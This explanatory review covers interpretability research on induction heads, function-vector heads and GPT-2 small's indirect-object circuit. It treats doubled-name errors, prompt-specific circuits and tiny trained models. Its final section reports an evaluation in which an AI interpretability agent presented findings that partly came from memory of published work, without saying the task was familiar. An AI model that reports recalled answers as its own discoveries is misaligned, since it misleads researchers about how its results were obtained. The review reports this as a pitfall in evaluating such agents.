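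The simple rule is ambiguous when the current token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the sequence. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences where this happens constantly. They arranged a few random tokens into chunks with fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then repeated the chunks in shuffled order. After "c", the next token is "a" in the second chunk but "b" in the third, so a model has to use what came before "c" to predict which comes next. In a harder version, the chunks themselves followed fixed orders within larger chunks.

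Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to all previous successors of a token. Saanum and colleagues call these heads static. Other induction heads, in later layers, which they call adaptive, increasingly attended to the successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. When the researchers disabled all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

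The adaptive heads also seem to help with ordinary language. One prompt describes visits to San Antonio to see the Alamo and to San Francisco to see the Golden Gate bridge. It ends with the writer realising, on seeing the Alamo, "how much I liked San". An adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both.

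The most unexpected result came from disabling a head in that model that always attends one place back. In the original account, such a head only records the previous token, so disabling it should stop an induction head in the next layer from finding successors at all. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. Saanum and colleagues conclude that the earlier head passes on wider context. This is possible because, by the middle of a deep model, the stream at the previous position already contains information from many earlier tokens. But other previous-token heads may still have supplied the record of the previous token, so the experiment doesn't show that this head plays no part in ordinary induction.

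### Falling loss is not the same as learning a task

Olsson and colleagues' largest claim was that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in models of any size. Whether this is true has turned out to depend on what "in-context learning" means. Their score measures how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, but many other researchers use the term for *few-shot learning*, in which a model does a task on a new case after seeing several examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two, but said that falling loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks.

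Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the two separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their few-shot prompts contained ten worked examples and a new question whose answer did not appear in the prompt, so the models could not find it by literal copying. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output seems to represent the task itself. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

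In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, though less than disabling function-vector heads. But heads that score high on one property tend to score high on the other, even though few rank at the top for both. They therefore repeated the test, sparing any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

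The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the advantage of late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two measures clearly track different abilities, which explains much of the apparent contradiction, but not all of it. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head didn't affect the late-token advantage much more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in small models. Several differences in method might explain this, including which heads were spared and whether later attention was frozen.

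Sparing the overlapping heads also limits what the second test can show. If a head contributes to few-shot learning by doing induction but also scores highly as a function-vector head, the test never removes it as an induction head. The results show only that heads which do just token induction matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models. Induction in the overlapping heads could still matter.

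In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and kept rising for the rest of training. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were removed during training.

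How much induction explains also depends on which heads count as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified them with repeated random tokens, a test that would miss many concept induction heads. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the strongest concept induction head was also the strongest function-vector head by a wide margin, although concept induction scores and function-vector scores were only weakly related overall.

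The two groups still do different things in translation. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the same word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept heads changed the word but not the output language. Disabling either group made translation worse. Few-shot translation thus seems to need one group to supply the task and the other to supply the word. The second role is close to the looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

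## Later prompts on which the indirect-object algorithm should fail

The three-step algorithm for indirect objects removes every name that occurs more than once and outputs the remaining name. If both names occur twice, none remains. Such sentences are easy to write, so researchers who have tested the algorithm inside GPT-2 small can test it again using only the model's outputs.

### Repeating Mary's name

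Wang and colleagues made such sentences by adding a short statement about the indirect object to the middle of their usual templates. They wrote five such statements, including "Mary had a good day" and "Mary was tired", and chose them to be independent of the context. In a passage such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", the right answer is still Mary.

Besides repeating a name, the extra sentence makes the passage longer and separates the last clause from the first mention of the two names, and either change could cause errors. The team therefore ran a control in which the extra sentence was about the subject, as in "John had a good day". The length and the rest of the wording stay the same, but John now occurs three times and Mary once.

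| Prompts | Mentions of John | Mentions of Mary | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of Mary | John's logit is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3 | 1 | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

With an extra Mary, GPT-2 small made errors more than 30 times as often as on ordinary sentences. At the average logit difference, the odds for Mary over John fell from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The extra length isn't the cause, because the model did slightly better with an extra John than on ordinary sentences.

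These errors could come from a minority of sentences on which the model fails completely, or from a weaker preference for Mary everywhere. The published averages fit a general weakening fairly well. On ordinary sentences the standard deviation of the logit difference is about 1.42. If every sentence lost the same 2.32 points and the scores followed a bell curve, the share below zero would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.23}{1.42}\right) \approx 19\%$$

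where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. That is not far from 23.4%, although a mixture of broken and intact sentences could produce the same figures.

The prediction could easily have been wrong, because the extra Mary should have made little difference to a model that only avoided repeating the subject of the last clause.

Wang and colleagues concede, however, that the examples are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. Redwood's public call for behaviours described the heuristic as filling in the name that had appeared only once, and anyone who wanted to break that heuristic would probably try repeating the other name. The circuit gave the team a reason to expect this test to work, but the result supports the heuristic more directly than it supports the 26-head circuit.

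The greater-than study patched its circuit on the reversed war prompts and showed that the circuit was causing the errors. Wang and colleagues did not trace the doubled-name errors in this way, and they say they don't fully understand them. They did notice that the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from John, attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither their ordinary sentences nor their three-name sentences contain a second Mary, so their analysis of the circuit doesn't cover this case.

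### Why most of the answers are still right

GPT-2 small still gives Mary the higher logit in 76.6% of the doubled-name sentences. The algorithm, taken literally, favours neither name, so the logit difference should be about zero and the error rate about 50%. The extra Mary moved the average logit difference about 65% of the way to zero, and the error rate a little less than halfway to 50%.

The sharp rise in errors suggests that the model relies on detecting repeated names, but it still gives many right answers, so removing repeated names can't be its whole rule. The behaviour of the S-inhibition heads suggests how both can be true.

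On ordinary sentences, heads at the second "John" pass on the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from that name. The same heads may pass on the position of the first "Mary" when they reach the second. The S-inhibition heads would then receive two conflicting signals, one against each name. The model would have no preference if they drew equally on both, but would still prefer "Mary", less strongly than usual, if they drew more on the signal from the second "John".

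A rough calculation shows how uneven the split would have to be. Let $a$ be the share of the signal that counts against John, and suppose that a signal against Mary does as much harm as a signal against John does good:

$$3.55\,(2a - 1) = 1.23 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.67$$

A split of two to one would therefore be enough. Assuming symmetry is reasonable, because the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16 when the team gave the S-inhibition heads signals that pointed to the wrong name. But Wang and colleagues didn't report how these heads divide their attention on doubled-name sentences, so the explanation is a guess. If it is right, the model weighs repetitions against each other and usually gives more weight to the one in the last clause.

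Mary is the grammatical subject of all five extra sentences. Another possible explanation is that the model is less likely to predict names that were recently subjects, whether or not they were repeated. The control can't rule this out because it makes John a subject only one more time. The internal results on ordinary sentences support the repetition explanation, but they don't show that repetition caused these particular errors.

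### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A simple first test would be to change Mary's grammatical role. "Everyone was glad to see Mary" repeats her name without making her a subject. If repetition causes the errors, this sentence should increase them about as much as "Mary was tired" does. If the model avoids earlier subjects, the sentence should increase errors much less.

Adding a third Mary would test whether the model follows the literal algorithm or weighs repetitions. The literal algorithm removes both names once each is repeated, so another mention should change nothing. If the S-inhibition heads weigh competing signals, a third Mary would probably draw more of their attention and cause more errors. These comparisons would need the same pairs of names throughout, because *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* found that some pairs cause errors even when only the subject is repeated.

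Patching could show which heads cause the errors, but outputs alone can't. Researchers could run "John and Mary went to the store. Kate was tired. John gave a drink to" and copy what the duplicate token and induction heads write at "Kate" into the same position in the doubled-name sentence. This would remove the signal that Mary has occurred before. If Mary's lead recovered, those heads would be responsible for at least part of the loss. If it didn't, the extra Mary must reduce the lead in some other way.

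Another test would compare the circuit's errors with the model's, sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues did this on ordinary prompts, but 26,000 sentences contained only 225 errors. At an error rate of 23.4%, the same number of doubled-name sentences would contain about 6,000. If the 26-head circuit failed on the same sentences as the full model, that would be good evidence that it contains the cause of the errors. An equal number of errors on different sentences would be much weaker evidence.

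The circuit might well fail this test. On ordinary prompts, it reproduced only about 15% of the model's errors when the replacement activations were averaged and 40.6% when they came from single three-name sentences. In the second case, its agreement with the model's correct answers fell to 91.2%. Circuits found by automated search did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors with averaged activations, even though the searches were designed to match the model's output and not just the right answers.

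A comparison of errors also needs a control, because a circuit that merely gives the correct name a lower probability will reproduce some of the model's errors by chance. Zhang and colleagues reproduced more errors by taking the replacement activations from prompts that the model got wrong, but adding a constant to the logit of the subject's name reproduced at least as many.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

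All of these tests treat the sentences as one task with one mechanism. The original team suspected that different templates use subtly different circuits, but couldn't show it because their method averaged over many sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt.

Their method starts from the score that determines how much a head at position $d$ attends to position $s$. Leaving out details that vary between models, the score is

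$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $\Omega$ is the matrix the head uses to match queries with keys. The right-hand side splits that matrix into separate channels. Channel $k$ contributes to the score when the stream at $d$ contains the pattern $u_k$ and the stream at $s$ contains the matching pattern $v_k$. The number $\sigma_k$ is the channel's strength. The tracing then works backwards:

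1. Find the components that directly raise the right name's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, split the streams at $d$ and $s$ into what every earlier component wrote, and split each of those contributions by channel.
3. Estimate how much each piece adds to the head's attention. Remove the most important pieces until the attention falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Add the components that wrote those pieces to the circuit, and repeat the process for any attention heads among them.

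This requires only one ordinary run of the model and no contrast input, so it avoids having to choose what to compare a sentence with. But it depends on the threshold, and it can't trace what led an MLP to write a signal. The second limitation matters because GPT-2 small can't do the task with most of its MLPs disabled.

Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and kept those the model answered correctly. They measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared, then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for ABBA sentences (Mary, John, John) and one for BABA sentences (John, Mary, John). They found no clear grouping by wording within either cluster. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording.

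The original team's suspicion therefore seems partly right. GPT-2 small's circuits do vary, but mainly with the order of the names, which the team had deliberately balanced.

Much of the difference comes from the input to head 9.9, one of the three main name movers. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at "to". Because the two match, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly".

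In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer, "Justin", is the first of the two names, so a signal that marks the second item can't identify it. Head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, such as "tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror a preceding element".

These labels help to explain the position signal, which affected GPT-2 small's choice more than the name itself did. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had suggested that the signal depends on whether a name came before or after "and". The labels came from a different method but point to a similar idea, a mark for the second item in a pair. However, a language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive.

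Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two name orders, partly because the signals reaching head 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions. But a single mechanism would also produce this, because John is in the first slot in one order and the second in the other, so any signal that means "avoid John's slot" has to change. Wang and colleagues had already found that giving the S-inhibition heads the position signal from the opposite order makes the model prefer John. The better evidence for two mechanisms is that the traces show a specific mark for the second slot and nothing equally specific for the first.

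Name order has an effect outside GPT-2 small too. Franco and colleagues also traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

If GPT-2 small treats the names as a pair, that could also help explain why it succeeds on doubled names. The rule "answer with the other member of the pair" gives Mary whenever John is the current subject, however often the passage mentions Mary. It would be useful to know whether the model fails equally often on ABBA and BABA sentences when both names are repeated, but Wang and colleagues published only one error rate for both types combined.

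### What an average over templates can hide

A circuit that scores well on a mixed set of prompts may contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing tasks on purpose. In one case, half of the prompts were additions and half asked which object was in which box. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

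| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit. It scores well because it contains parts of two mechanisms, but one could not tell this from the scores alone.

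The same could be true of the 26-head circuit. Its score of 87% is an average over both name orders, so it can't show whether every head works in both. A direct test would be to find one circuit using only ABBA sentences and another using only BABA sentences, then try each on the other's prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* ran this kind of test on broader variants of the task, which changed the number of people, the grammar or the kind of names. In six of the seven pairs of variants tested in GPT-2 small, the circuit for one variant worked on the other's prompts but not the reverse. In the seventh pair, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms overlap. These variants differ from each other more than the original templates do, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 26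 heads.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* is more pessimistic. It reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different templates of the same task, whether indirect object identification, greater-than or subject–verb agreement. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express the task in endless ways, and it suggests defining a task as the set of prompts on which a model uses the same circuit.

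That definition would make it trivially true that each task has one circuit. Behavioural researchers also couldn't say which prompts belong to a task until someone had looked inside the model. The pessimism may go too far, because a new wording doesn't always bring a new circuit. Franco and colleagues found no clear grouping among 15 wordings in GPT-2 small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compared variants of repeated-sequence completion, a task close to induction, and found that circuits transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons.

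In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small most plausibly uses many of the same heads for both name orders but sends them partly different information. If so, a list of heads found by averaging over templates can be largely correct even though the description of the information passed between them is incomplete.

### Tiny models that give the same answers

Name order changes how a single model finds the answer, and Adhikari shows how much the method can also vary between models that behave alike. These models learned a simplified version of the task, in which each sequence contains only a start marker, three names, a middle marker and the answer. In "John, Mary, John" the answer is Mary, and in "John, Mary, Mary" it is John. The models had no MLPs, and their residual streams had only eight dimensions.

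A single head did no better than chance at choosing between the first two names, whereas two heads in the same layer always chose correctly. A model with one head in each of two layers performed about as well but used a different method.

In the two-layer model, the first head gathers information at the third name, and the second head uses it to choose the answer. Adhikari tested this by subtracting the first layer's output from different inputs to the second head. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the subtraction affected the second head's queries, by 93% for its values and by 27% for its keys. The process is a little like the one in GPT-2 small, which also collects information at the repeated name before using it at the end of the sentence.

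The one-layer model can't work this way, because it has no later head to use what the first one gathers. Adhikari describes one of its heads as finding the odd name out, since its attention maps show it attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two names is different. But for any particular pair of names, a head in a one-layer model can't do that. Suppose the first two names are John and Mary. The ratio between the attention they receive at the end is

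$$\frac{A_1}{A_2} = e^{\,s(\text{John},\,1)\;-\;s(\text{Mary},\,2)}$$

where $s$ is the head's score for a name in a given slot. The third name doesn't appear in the formula, so the ratio is the same whether that name is John or Mary. If the maps change with the third name, the change must come from averaging over different pairs of names. The model could get the right answer without searching for the odd name, for instance by adding the first two names and subtracting the third:

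$$\text{John} + \text{Mary} - \text{John} = \text{Mary}$$

Adhikari also trained the one-layer model without positional information, so at the end of the prompt it could use only which names had occurred and how often. It reached about 70% accuracy, so counting names helped, but the model needed positional information to reach 100%.

A researcher could record a model's answers to all 60 possible sequences and still not know whether it had one layer or two, let alone which procedure it used. Researchers can always test GPT-2 small on another sentence, and the doubled names show that a well-chosen one can reveal a lot. But more correct answers on the same kind of sentence would add very little.

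Adhikari suggests that models trained on many tasks may develop more complicated circuits than any one task needs, so the tiny models don't show that GPT-2 small has an undiscovered simpler circuit. The tiny models' task, with three names in fixed slots, also leaves out most of what makes the English sentences difficult, including a possible second mention of Mary.

### Recall that can pass for discovery

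The indirect-object circuit is now so well known that it is used to test AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 18 heads from the circuit and 20 prompts, and had to run its own experiments to work out what each head does. Its explanations often matched the published ones.

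The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, without any experiments. It listed the heads and their functions almost correctly, although it added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the published list of duplicate token heads. The agent hadn't mentioned in its earlier analysis that the task was familiar, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, so someone who read only those explanations could easily have mistaken recall for discovery.

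Recall of the published answer doesn't explain everything the agent did. The researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones, and its explanations became much less accurate once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, which wouldn't have happened if it had only been reciting. Smaller shares made little difference, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

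The agent also designed new prompts, including "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave", which was meant to test whether position or identity matters more. The prompt repeats both names, so the published three-step algorithm gives no answer.
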